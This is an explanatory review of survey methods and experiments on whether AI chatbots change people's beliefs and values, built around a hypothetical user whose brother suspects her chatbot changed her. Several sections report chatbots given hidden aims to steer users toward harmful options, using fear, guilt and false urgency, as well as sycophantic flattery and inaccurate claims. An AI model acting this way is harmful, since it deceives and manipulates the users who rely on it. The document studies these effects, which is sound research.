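Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, turned the pattern that Converse noticed into a test. They compared two accounts of what people are doing when their answers change. People may be updating, so that each change becomes the starting point for the next answer. Or they may have settled positions that they wander away from and come back to. The test predicts a person's third answer from the first two:

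expected third answer = α + β × (φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer)

Here α is a constant and β measures how predictable the third answer is. The most important number is φ, the weight on the more recent of the two earlier answers. If people have settled positions, both earlier answers are equally good evidence of those positions, so φ is 0.5. If people update and keep the change, φ moves towards 1.

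Kiley and Vaisey ran this on 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed people three times at two-year intervals between 2006 and 2014. For most questions, φ was between 0.5 and 0.6. About 40% of the questions showed no evidence of updating.

For example, the survey asked whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape, and 257 of 2,259 people changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of these changes were noise or passing moods, about half of those people, or 129, would give the new answer again two years later. The actual number was 147. Kiley and Vaisey count the extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as evidence of lasting change. That count may be slightly low, since the total would also be 147 if 37 people had changed for good and half of the other 220 had given the new answer again. But 37 is still under 2% of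 the sample.

In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021), the same researchers, Vaisey and Kiley, applied a different statistical method to the same questions, treating each three-round panel separately. Settled positions explained the answers better than updating did in 71% of 536 cases, updating explained them better in 16%, and the rest were unclear. Vaisey and Kiley advise assuming that a changed survey answer will not be permanent.

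That is a good starting assumption for Ruth, but it doesn't prove she will change back. The test can't distinguish a misread question from a sincere opinion that lasted three months, and three months of refusing to drink the water would matter to her children. However, views on gay marriage did change for good in those years, while politicians were changing theirs, and so did some habits that other people help keep up, such as going to church. A chatbot that Ruth talks to every day might help keep up a new belief in a similar way, but these surveys didn't test that.

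### How much people change without a manipulator

The best-known case of a large and lasting change comes from Bennington College, then a women's college in Vermont. The psychologist Theodore Newcomb joined the college soon after it opened in the 1930s and measured students' political attitudes during their time there. Most came from rich, conservative families, and they generally became less conservative the longer they stayed. Researchers found many of them again around 1960 and in the 1980s, and on the whole they had kept the politics they acquired at college. Grantome's summary of the last round describes a plan to interview about 400 of them by telephone, which would give measurements at three points over roughly fifty years.

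Newcomb was politically involved at the college he was studying. *Theodore Mead Newcomb*, the National Academies' memoir of him, describes him helping to organise student political groups and a teachers' union there. A conservative father might well have complained that Bennington had manipulated his daughter, though most people would say it had educated her. Comparing her attitudes before and after couldn't show which description was right.

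The Bennington students were also at the age when people change most. Krosnick and Alwin's *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change* reports, from American election surveys, that political attitudes are very open to change in late adolescence and early adulthood, then become much less so and stay that way. Kiley and Vaisey found a similar difference on some of their questions, but on most they found no consistent effect of age. So a lasting change in a woman of 41 is somewhat more surprising than the same change in a student of 19.

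Longer studies find more change than Kiley and Vaisey did. Lersch's *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) used six long-running panels to challenge the idea that lasting change is rare in adults. It found lasting change on most questions, but the change was small. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, by Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, puts the average change in Lersch's study at about 0.07 SD over ten years, which is less than two points on a scale with an SD of 25.

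An average like that can hide large individual changes in opposite directions, so Edelmann and colleagues measured how much of the variation in people's answers comes from lasting individual change. They used 609 questions on attitudes, beliefs, values and behaviour from seven panels in five countries. Lasting change typically accounted for 3% to 8% of the variance, and error and passing fluctuation for 22% to 37%. Stable differences between people accounted for most of the rest. By a rough calculation, if lasting change accounts for 5% of the variance and people drift steadily, a typical person moves about 19 points between the start and end of a panel, or about one point every six months if the panel lasts ten years.

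Real people don't drift so evenly. Lersch's study points to evidence of lasting change after major life transitions, and Ruth's promotion in May might have been one. It's also less clear how far these figures apply to value priorities, because many of the questions were about politics, religion or family roles, and few asked people to weigh one broad goal against another. Still, if Ruth's answers really moved by 40 points in six months, ordinary drift would be a poor explanation.

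Because lasting change is rare, a single positive result is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose ten out of 1,000 adults have changed their minds for good about some question. Even if the reliable change index caught all ten, it would also flag about 50 of the other 990 by chance, so five out of six positive results would be wrong. A positive result for Ruth is more likely to be right because she wasn't picked at random. Martin had noticed something, and she had applied for a job in another city. But a company that screened all its users this way would mostly alarm people who hadn't changed.

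### How many measurements are enough

No study has tested a rule for a case like Ruth's. The arithmetic and the panel evidence suggest that it is reasonable to say one person's belief has changed if all of these hold:

1. She answered about ten closely related questions at two sittings before the suspected influence, at least a month apart, and at two sittings afterwards, at least three months apart.
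2. Someone named the belief in question, and the formula, before seeing the later answers.
3. The average of the later sittings differs from the average of the earlier ones by at least 15 points on a 0–100 scale.
4. Most of the difference is still there at the last sitting.
5. Her answers on comparison topics, which she never discussed with the chatbot, have not moved in the same way, and neither have her ratings of fixed examples such as the imaginary neighbour.

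The 15-point threshold depends on the SD of 25 and reliability of 0.7. With fully independent errors, 9 points would be enough, but if the answers at each sitting share a fifth of their error variance, the threshold is just over 14. With that much shared error, the 15-point rule will miss a real change of 13 points more often than it detects one, so a person whose measured change is under 15 points may still have changed.

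The three months are also a judgement. They give a bad week or a passing worry time to fade, but they are too short to show that a change is permanent. Kiley and Vaisey waited two years between interviews. It seems sensible to wait at least a year after the first of the later sittings before calling a change lasting, and to say only "changed so far" until then.

Ruth has no spring scores, so she can't meet this rule, but Martin can apply the same idea to her old messages and diaries. Several mentions of drinking tap water in different months, followed by several months of buying bottled water, would be good evidence that her belief changed. The job application is a single act, so to show that her priorities have changed, he would need to find her repeatedly choosing work over family in situations where she used to choose family.

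## What experiments show AI conversations do to beliefs and values

Without spring scores for Ruth, Martin may turn to experiments on other people. If chatbots often change what people believe and care about, it is more plausible that one changed his sister. Most experiments since 2025 have found that a five-to-ten-minute conversation shifts people's views on average. How long the shift lasts is much less clear, and few of the experiments measured the kind of values that matter in Ruth's choice between career and family.

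### A chatbot that argued about right and wrong

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, make the boldest claim. They had 53 young adults in Hong Kong read eight short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job poorly. Participants rated how immoral each event was from 1 to 9, talked with a chatbot for five minutes, and rated the same event again. For four of the events, the chatbot discussed the event and secretly tried to change the rating. For the other four, it chatted about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight events again.

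The chatbot argued ratings above 5 down and ratings below 5 up, and chose a direction at random when the rating was exactly 5. It brought up considerations such as foreseeable harm and the duties of someone's role to make people stricter, and motives and pressure to make them more lenient. It was instructed never to reveal which way it was pushing.

The table shows average ratings for the 26 people whose ratings it argued in both directions:

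| Events | First rating | After the chat | Two weeks later | Expected from regression alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued down | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 | 6.86 |
| Argued up | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 | 3.85 |
| Control | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 | 5.40 |

Both sets of ratings the chatbot tried to change moved in the direction it argued for and stayed there, while the control ratings hardly moved. But the chatbot nearly always argued towards the middle of the scale, and regression to the mean would move ratings the same way. This was more likely because the researchers had picked events that a pilot group rated between 4.6 and 4.9 on average.

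The control ratings in the table can't rule this out because they combine high and low first ratings. If the high ones drifted down and the low ones drifted up, the average would stay near 5.4. The study's overall measure of persuasion has the same flaw. It counts movement towards the middle as a success when the chatbot was persuading, but upward and downward movements cancel out in the control condition.

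The last column of the table is a rough estimate of how much regression to expect. It uses the same formula for an estimated true score as Ruth's expected water rating, with a group average of 5.4. The reliability of these ratings is unknown, so the estimate assumes 0.7, which is typical of survey questions about beliefs and values. On that assumption, regression alone would explain the whole fall in the ratings that the chatbot argued down, but less than half of the rise in those it argued up.

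Teng and colleagues tried to address this problem in a supplementary analysis that splits the control ratings into those that started above 5 and those that started below. This makes the comparison much fairer. Between the first and second ratings, the ratings that the chatbot argued down fell more than the high control ratings (p = 0.045), and those it argued up rose more than the low ones (p = 0.008). So the chatbot probably had an immediate effect, although the evidence that it made people more lenient is weak.

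Even this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the chatbot's arguments from the effect of thinking about the event again. People who spent five minutes discussing cats and dogs could remember their first number and repeat it. Those who discussed the event had to reconsider it, which might have moved their answers toward the middle even if the chatbot had argued for nothing. A control chatbot that discussed the same event neutrally would have tested this.

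The supplementary analysis doesn't establish that the effect lasted. It compares the second and third ratings, which cover the two weeks after the conversation. Over that time, the high control ratings fell significantly, while the ratings that the chatbot had already argued down stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues conclude that the persuasion persisted independently of regression. But the same result means that the control ratings were moving closer to the persuaded ones. Showing a lasting effect would require testing whether the persuaded ratings moved further than the matching control ratings between the first day and the follow-up, and the study doesn't report that test.

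The evidence for lasting strictness is somewhat better. The low control ratings rose a little over the two weeks, but not by significantly more than the persuaded ones, and the total rise of 1.5 points is larger than regression to the mean would plausibly produce. However, this comparison involves only about 20 people. The study also describes the effects as growing stronger over the two weeks, but the second and third ratings did not differ significantly for either direction of persuasion. Choosing the direction at random for every event would have avoided most of these problems, because regression would then have helped the chatbot about as often as it hindered it.

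A rating of one manager's favouritism is a judgement about a particular case, so it is closer to an attitude than to a value. If five minutes of argument had changed participants' broad commitment to fairness, we might expect a lasting change in their views on punishment too. They also rated how much punishment each person deserved, and the chatbot's overall effect on those ratings had disappeared by the follow-up.

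### A chatbot that tried not to persuade

Rahman and colleagues did measure value priorities, and they used a better control group. They asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. One dilemma, very like Ruth's, came from someone deciding whether to take a better-paid, more senior job in another city or stay in a place that both partners liked.

Each participant gave advice on three dilemmas and filled in a different third of the PVQ-RR values questionnaire after each one. Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The chatbot had instructions to help them think without recommending anything or promoting any values. The other 50 read a fixed text, also written by AI, that went over the considerations already in the dilemma. Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma.

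The researchers scored how much each person prioritized personal concerns, such as achievement and independence, over social ones, such as security and care for others. Compared with the readers, people who talked to a chatbot shifted towards personal concerns by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. Most of the change came from Self-Enhancement, which includes achievement. Their original answers about caring for others hardly fell.

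Martin says Ruth has moved in this direction, and no one had told the chatbots to push anyone that way. But after the third dilemma, which took about six minutes, the differences between the groups were close to zero. Roughly a third of the convergence came from the readers, who had also been drifting towards personal concerns, and the rest came from the chatbot users moving back.

Regression to the mean can't explain the shift, because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random and every group would regress by about the same amount. It is less certain that what the chatbots said caused it. The conversations took several minutes longer than reading the text, and people who spend that time thinking about a job offer might come to care more about achievement without a chatbot's help. The experiment also differed from Ruth's situation, because the participants were advising strangers,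 while she was making a decision about her own life and went back to the chatbot every day.

### Why one change lasted and the other faded

Part of the answer may be that Teng and colleagues' effect was less durable than it seemed. Regression to the mean takes time to appear when people remember their first answers, so it would make an effect measured after two weeks look durable. In Rahman and colleagues' study, it would have affected the chatbot users and the readers alike.

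If the moral judgements really did last, the chatbots' instructions may explain why. Teng and colleagues' chatbot gave people reasons to change a particular answer, and they could recall those reasons when they saw the same event again. Rahman and colleagues' chatbots only discussed a decision, which may have made achievement seem more important for a few minutes, until the next dilemma brought other concerns to mind.

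The two studies also tested persistence differently. Teng and colleagues repeated the same eight questions, whereas Rahman and colleagues changed both the dilemma and the questionnaire items. Rahman's participants might have favoured personal concerns again if they had returned to the dilemma they had discussed. Neither study varied only the instructions, so they can't show which difference mattered.

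Value priorities don't always return to normal so quickly. Rahman and colleagues cite an earlier 30-minute exercise, designed to change people's values, whose effects were still detectable four weeks later. A chatbot might therefore produce a lasting change if it tried to, or if it kept bringing up the same concerns. A baseline questionnaire filled in straight after using a chatbot may pick up a temporary shift, so it is better to fill it in at another time.

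### Political attitudes after a month

The largest experiments concern politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after. The average persuasive conversation moved them by 9.4 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by about 16 points, or 26 if they disagreed at the start.

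The models were most persuasive when they supplied a lot of information. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked better than telling it to use stories or appeal to people's moral views. Giving a model information about the person increased its effect by less than half a point on average. But in the most persuasive combinations, about 30% of the checkable claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition. The false claims didn't seem to cause the persuasion, since telling one model to make things up did not increase its effect.

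These results suggest that Martin should look for more than flattery when he reads Ruth's transcripts. If the chatbot changed her mind about the water, it may have used a long series of plausible claims about pipes and lead, which he can check.

One month after the conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained, or roughly 4 points if the original effect was about 10.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested whether chatbots could persuade voters in the 2024 American presidential election and similar contests in Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, 2,306 people talked with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Their preferences moved two or three points out of 100 towards the chatbot's candidate. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, note that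 this is larger than the average effect of a political advertisement. They also report that about a third of the shift persisted a month later, which they take as a reply to critics who would expect such effects to fade quickly.

The figure of one third is weaker than it seems. Lin and colleagues calculated it by using the change in each person's answer right after the conversation to predict the change from their starting answer a month later. If a voter whose real position is 40 marks 30 by mistake before the conversation, then marks 40 right after it and again a month later, she appears to have made a lasting 10-point change even though her opinion stayed the same.

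Lin and colleagues' adjustment for the first answer only partly solves the problem. If nobody changed their mind and each answer had a reliability of 0.7 with independent errors, the method would still show about 41% of the change persisting. This doesn't appear in their simulations because the first two answers are simulated without error. The real data mix noise with genuine persuasion, so the true figure needn't be zero.

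Lin and colleagues also ran a more direct test, comparing the pro-Harris and pro-Trump groups at the follow-up. About 26% of the effect on candidate preference seemed to remain, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Of the five outcomes they compared this way, only the probability of voting for Harris still differed significantly. They reasonably point out that a smaller effect is hard to detect in a smaller sample.

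Better evidence that some persuasion lasts comes from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), which compared people who had talked with a chatbot arguing in favour of immigration with a placebo group. The chatbot's effect was still detectable when 3,412 participants answered again five weeks later. A video of a human making the case worked about as well. Chatbots may since have become more persuasive than humans, because *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports experiments with 6,923 people in which AI outperformed skilled human persuaders, including elite debaters.

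These results all concern attitudes or voting intentions. Experiments on conspiracy theories have found that changes in factual beliefs can last too. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes two studies of 14,779 British adults, in which chatbots tried to get people to do things like donate money or sign a real petition with their name and email address. The chatbots had sizeable effects on what people did. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people had a 20-minute conversation with an AI and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships.

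It is harder to say how much persuasion happens outside experiments. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that participants in the election studies knew the chatbot would try to persuade them. Ruth did not know this about hers. But researchers also paid the participants to stay for the whole conversation, while a voter at home can leave the chat at any time.

### Chatbots with a hidden aim

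In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) set out to study influence that, unlike some political persuasion, was clearly manipulative. They gave 233 people three imaginary decisions about purchases, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or about emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with a chatbot for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

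One group used a neutral chatbot that tried to help them. A second group's chatbot secretly earned points for steering them towards a particular harmful option, and a third group's chatbot did too but also had a list of psychological tactics. On emotional problems, people switched to a harmful option in about 42% of cases with either manipulative chatbot and 13% with the neutral one. On financial decisions, they switched in about 60% of cases with the manipulative chatbots. The paper reports 36% for the neutral chatbot in its abstract and 28% in its results, but either figure is much lower than for the manipulative chatbots.

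The list of tactics made little difference to how often people switched, which fits Akbulut and colleagues' results. Someone who searches Ruth's transcripts for guilt trips and false urgency may therefore miss the conversations that affected her most.

Sabour and colleagues measured preferences in made-up situations where a bad choice had no real consequences. They rightly told participants the truth straight afterwards, so the study can't show how long the influence would have lasted. It is good evidence that a chatbot with a hidden aim can change a decision while someone is making it, but not that it changes the person's values.

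### Using a chatbot for weeks

Ruth used her chatbot every day for six months, so studies of regular use should be more relevant to her than studies of single conversations. The longest randomised studies available by late 2026 lasted only a few weeks.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to Ruth's situation. Its five experiments included a three-week study of Americans who used a chatbot that flattered and agreed with them. By the end, participants were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions. This supports the idea that Ruth could have come to depend on her chatbot and grown impatient with Martin. It doesn't show that she would have come to care less about her family in general,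 since someone can find her brother tiresome and still put him ahead of her job.

Other studies looked for benefits as well as harm. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested a well-being app for six weeks. Participants used it on about three and a half days a week, and their resilience and sense of belonging improved compared with a control group. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants either used a companion chatbot or played word games for at least ten minutes a day, and the researchers surveyed them again four weeks after the study ended. The word games helped separate the chatbot's effects from those of any new daily habit. The outcomes measured included loneliness, self-esteem and views of AI.

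*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) measured whether participants believed AI is conscious after a month of conversations with AI, some of it designed to seek a relationship with the user. The researchers asked about this belief only at the end of the study, so they could compare the groups but not tell which people had changed their minds.

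The main outcomes of these studies were well-being, relationships and views of AI, not how people rank their broad goals. So there is still no good experimental estimate of how six months with a chatbot affects someone's value priorities. Small shifts might add up if each conversation starts before the effect of the last one has worn off, or they might shrink as the user gets used to the chatbot and stops paying much attention to it. Nobody can work out which happened to Ruth by multiplying the effect of a ten-minute conversation by the number of days.

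### Why users can't tell who was influenced

Rahman and colleagues tested whether people influenced by a chatbot thought differently of it. After the conversation, participants rated the chatbot on seven measures, including how likeable, intelligent and trustworthy it was. The ratings did not significantly predict whose values had shifted. With 150 people, the study could have missed a modest connection, but nobody could have used the ratings to identify the people whose values had shifted. Participants' advice contained words and ideas from their own conversations, but this didn't explain whose values shifted either.

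Participants in Teng and colleagues' study liked the persuasive chatbot about as much as the neutral one and found it about as convincing. The researchers conclude that people were unaware of the influence, but these ratings don't show that, because a person can notice that a chatbot is arguing for something and still like it. To test awareness, the researchers would have had to ask participants what they thought the chatbot was trying to do.

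Sabour and colleagues have slightly better evidence on this point. Between 76% and 87% of the people who used a manipulative chatbot called it helpful. In the financial decisions, 13% to 29% said without being asked that they had noticed signs of a hidden motive, compared with only 8% to 10% in the emotional ones. Ruth's conversations about her career and her family were probably more like the emotional ones.

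So if Ruth says the chatbot has been helpful and never pushed her, she may be sincere, but Martin can't treat her answer as evidence that it had no effect. He also can't treat her fondness for it as a sign that it changed her mind, because many people in these studies liked a chatbot that hadn't changed theirs.

### From an average to one person

The averages are not much more help. An average shift of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest didn't move. In the second case, an experiment that reports only the average doesn't show whether Ruth would be among the few who changed a great deal or the majority who didn't change.

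Even a clear difference between groups leaves a lot of overlap between individual scores. In Rahman and colleagues' study, the largest shift was 0.43 points, among the ChatGPT users. If the scores follow a bell curve, someone who saw one participant's values score after the second dilemma would be right at most about 60% of the time when guessing whether she had talked to ChatGPT or read the fixed text, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

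Measuring the same person before and after is of limited help in detecting a shift this small. The scores for the four groups of values had an average reliability of about 0.76. If the score for personal concerns is equally reliable, one person's score would have to change by about 1.1 points to count as a reliable change. That is more than two and a half times the average shift among the ChatGPT users, so a participant who shifted by the average amount couldn't be reliably distinguished from one who hadn't shifted.

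Larger effects are more informative, but they still leave doubt about whether manipulation changed a particular person's choice. On the emotional problems in Sabour and colleagues' experiment, people switched to a harmful option in 42% of cases with a manipulative chatbot and in 13% with the neutral one. If the manipulation never stopped anyone from switching, about three in ten of the switches made with a manipulative chatbot would have happened without the manipulation.

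## Tracing one person's change to an AI and judging the means used

Sabour and colleagues' figures suggest how many of the switches in their experiment would have happened anyway, but not which ones. The researchers couldn't tell whether the manipulation made a particular participant switch, because she could make the decision for the first time only once, with either the manipulative chatbot or the neutral one. Martin has the same problem with Ruth.

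### What would have happened without the chatbot

*Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) discusses this problem using the case of Juanita, who took the cholesterol drug Lipitor for three years and developed diabetes. The usual question is whether she would have developed it but for the drug. The answer depends on what her actual treatment is compared with, which could be no drug, half the dose, or two years of treatment instead of three.

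Ruth's six months with the chatbot could be compared with six months without one, in which she might have searched the web and found the same readings about lead. They could also be compared with six months with a chatbot that didn't flatter her, which would have given her the same facts with less praise. The second comparison suits Martin's case better because he is complaining about manipulation.

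Whichever he chooses, he can only get a probability. *Individual Causation with Biased Data* (2023) considers a man who developed heart inflammation after a vaccination. Nobody can be certain whether the vaccine caused it, but data on similar people can help estimate how likely that is.

The estimate starts from the risk ratio, which is the share of people who changed with the influence divided by the share who changed without it. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, the switching rates of 42% and 13% on emotional problems give a ratio of 3.2, so the manipulation caused at least 29 of every 42 switches, or 69%. In general:

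probability of causation ≥ 1 − (1 ÷ risk ratio)

This probability is a minimum because the manipulation may also have put some people off a harmful option they would otherwise have chosen. A ratio above 2 makes it more likely than not that the influence caused the change, but a ratio below 2 doesn't rule this out, because the true probability can be well above the minimum.

The formula relies on the assumptions that Ruth resembles the people in the data and that her decision to use the chatbot reveals nothing about how she would have changed with or without it. The second assumption would hold if an experimenter had assigned her to the chatbot at random, but she chose to use it. If she started asking about her career because she was already becoming more ambitious, the formula could overstate the chatbot's responsibility for the change.

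It also treats a change as all or nothing. Juanita either has diabetes or doesn't, but Ruth's confidence in the water could have fallen by 30 points with the chatbot responsible for only 10 of them.

### Timing and comparison topics

No experiment resembles Ruth's six months closely enough to supply a risk ratio, so Martin has to look for evidence in her own history. He can start by checking when she first voiced her worry about the water. If she told friends about it before she mentioned it to the chatbot, the chatbot didn't start it.

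The fact that a change came after the conversations is much weaker evidence that the AI caused it. In *Tailored to you*, participants in every experimental group found their chatbot more competent and useful from one session to the next and felt closer to it. Someone who followed only one participant might have credited her version of the chatbot with changes that happened with every version.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a similar difficulty in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, for which they asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. By the end, participants were slightly less lonely but also socialised less with other people. Everyone had used the chatbot, so the researchers couldn't rule out that holidays or the time of year had caused both changes. Ruth's case also has an obvious rival explanation, her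 promotion in May.

Comparison topics, which Ruth never discussed with the chatbot, can help to separate a specific change from a general one. Suppose she had recorded a baseline after all, answering ten questions about the safety of each of four things at two sittings in the spring and two in the autumn. These invented scores are her average confidence, out of 100, that each is safe:

| Topic | Spring | Autumn | Change |
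|---|---|---|---|
| Tap water (discussed) | 80 | 50 | −30 |
| Playground equipment | 85 | 77 | −8 |
| Local buses | 74 | 70 | −4 |
| Fire precautions at school | 82 | 70 | −12 |

Ruth became less confident on all four topics. Her confidence fell by an average of 8 points on the three comparison topics, so 22 points of her 30-point fall on water are specific to water.

Under the earlier assumptions about noise, Ruth's 22-point difference is large enough to distinguish from noise. Subtracting the comparison topics adds their measurement error, but it also removes the effect of a bad day that lowered all her answers equally. To stand out from noise, the difference would have to exceed about 9 points if bad days affect all four topics alike, and about 16 if they affect each topic separately.

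So something specific to water probably changed her mind, but a series of newspaper articles about lead pipes could have produced the same results in the table. Ruth also chose the topics in her transcripts. People tend to ask about things that have begun to worry them, so her views on those topics may have been changing already.

Suppose a text from the day before she first asked the chatbot about water suggests that her confidence had already fallen to 60. Then 20 of the 30 points were lost before the conversations began. If she would have stayed at 60 without the chatbot, it accounts for only the last ten. But if her worry would have passed, as many changes in survey answers do, her confidence would have risen back towards 80. The chatbot might then be responsible for most of the fall, because it kept her worry from passing.

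Comparison topics can also hide part of an effect. If the chatbot taught Ruth to distrust official inspections in general, it may also have lowered her confidence in the school's fire precautions, and subtracting that drop would understate the chatbot's influence. Some comparison topics should therefore be unrelated to the beliefs in dispute.

For values, Martin would have to compare Ruth's original answers, because a rise in one centred score lowers the others.

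### Amount of use and borrowed wording

If the chatbot changed Ruth, we might expect more use to change her more. Fang and colleagues found that people who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after allowing for their scores at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, with daily averages ranging from one minute to 28, and someone having a bad month may turn to a chatbot more often.

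The researchers had randomly assigned the kind of chatbot and the kind of conversation. According to *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), an updated version of their report found no significant effects of either. That leaves an association between harm and the amount of use, which can't show that the extra use caused the harm. Similarly, Ruth may have used her chatbot most in July because she was most worried then.

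A chatbot may still have changed its users even if heavier users changed no more than lighter ones. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week break reduced loneliness more. This effect had no detectable link to how much time people had been spending on AI each day, but it was larger for people with older accounts. Some effects may therefore build up over months without depending much on the time spent each day. A factual belief can also change in one evening, and further hours of use then add nothing.

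Gaps in Ruth's use that she didn't choose, such as an outage or a week somewhere with no signal, would be more useful evidence. If her doubts eased during several such gaps and returned afterwards, it would be hard to argue that her worry was driving her use. Even then, a week away might calm her for other reasons.

Ruth's wording is another clue. Suppose she now talks about "legacy service lines", a phrase she never used before, and Martin finds it throughout her transcripts. He needs to check who used it first, since the chatbot may have picked it up from her. Fang and colleagues cite research showing that chatbots mirror the mood of a user's messages and tend to echo the user's beliefs. Ruth and the chatbot might also have both got the phrase from the water company's website.

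Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that could have distorted the user's view of reality. Most often, the user sought confirmation of a belief, got it, and built on it. They also found that people sent messages Claude had drafted for them, and that some later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". If Ruth's email to Martin sounds like the chatbot, the chatbot may simply have written it.

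A mistake that Ruth shares with the chatbot is better evidence. If the chatbot invented a 1994 report on the town's pipes and Ruth now cites that report, she almost certainly got it from the chatbot. This shows where one of her reasons came from, but she may already have been convinced when she adopted it.

### Taking a break from the chatbot

Martin could also ask Ruth to stop using the chatbot for two weeks to see whether she changes back. Zhao and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of the effects of such a break, although it measured loneliness and social life, not beliefs. The researchers used software that blocked more than 30 AI assistants. Participants who gave up AI for two weeks saw more people in person and felt better supported during that time than those who gave it up for one day. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have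 asked an AI.

This makes a break from the chatbot hard to interpret. If Ruth became less worried about the water, it might be because the chatbot was no longer reinforcing her worry, or because she was talking to Martin about it instead.

Having her start again may not settle the matter for Martin, because the effects of a break may persist after it ends. When Zhao and colleagues surveyed people two weeks after the experiment, the group that had taken the long break was still less lonely. Only 442 of the 625 participants answered, and the long-break group reported using AI less than the others, so they hadn't fully gone back to their old habits. Still, anyone who expected the loneliness to return when people resumed using the chatbot might have wrongly concluded that the break had no effect.

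If Ruth doesn't change during a break, that is even less informative. Teng and colleagues reported that some moral judgements were still changed two weeks after a five-minute conversation. If that is right, a two-week break would not have reversed them. People don't usually forget a claim just because they stop talking to whoever made it. A break is a better test of changes that depend on continued use, such as Ruth's habit of asking the chatbot before she asks anyone else. She and Martin should agree beforehand which changes they expect to fade.

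Most of these checks can point to the chatbot even when something else caused the change. Suppose a neighbour's story made Ruth worry about the water and she took that worry to the chatbot. Her conviction could still have hardened after the conversations began, changed more than her views on the comparison topics, grown along with her use and ended up in the chatbot's words. Martin might count these as four separate pieces of evidence against the chatbot, when the worry that began with the neighbour's story explains them all.

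Records from just before Ruth first raised the subject are therefore especially valuable. Martin can reasonably conclude that the chatbot probably caused much of the change if those records show no sign of doubt, the chatbot brought up the danger first, and Ruth repeats the report it invented. If she was already worried, he can usually say only that the chatbot may have made the worry worse.

### Whether manipulative tactics change more minds

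Even if the chatbot changed Ruth's mind, it may have done so by giving her good reasons, so Martin also has to judge the means it used. Counting the manipulative tactics in her transcripts is a tempting way to do this.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether such tactics correlate with changed minds. They distinguished a model's efficacy, which is how often people changed their beliefs or behaviour, from its propensity, which is how often it used manipulative techniques. They ran nine experiments on public policy, investments and health supplements, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

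Participants gave an opinion or preference on a scale from 0 to 100. About two-thirds then talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them in one direction. In half of these conversations, it had instructions to use manipulative techniques. In the other half, it had instructions not to deceive people or make things up. The rest of the participants read cards with one-sided arguments. Everyone then answered again and had a chance to act on their view, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

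Another AI model searched the policy conversations for eight manipulation techniques, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when Gemini had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% when it didn't. But the more frequent manipulation made little difference to people's opinions. Among those who were neutral or already leaned toward the position Gemini argued for, 56% became much more convinced when it had instructions to manipulate, compared with 55% when it didn't and 47% with the cards.

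The instructions mattered more in some of the other experiments. This table shows how many of the people who initially disagreed with the side being argued for ended up on that side:

| Subject | Told to manipulate | Told not to deceive | One-sided cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investments | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Health supplements | 55% | 41% | 46% |

The instructions to manipulate made a significant difference for supplements but not for investments, where both versions of the chatbot still changed many more minds than the cards did. Akbulut and colleagues counted techniques only in the policy conversations, so we can't tell from these results whether using techniques more often explains the difference for supplements.

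In the policy conversations, people were less likely to move towards Gemini's view when it had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it had disparaged a group of people or cast doubt on other sources of information. Gemini might have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting, so the appeal itself may not have made them less likely to change their view.

The investment results also show how much the choice of comparison matters. The shares in the first and last columns, 65% and 35%, give a risk ratio of about 1.85. By the earlier formula, the conversation caused at least 46% of the changes of side among people who talked to the manipulative version. The comparison group read one-sided cards, which were persuading people too, so the minimum would probably be higher if that group had read nothing.

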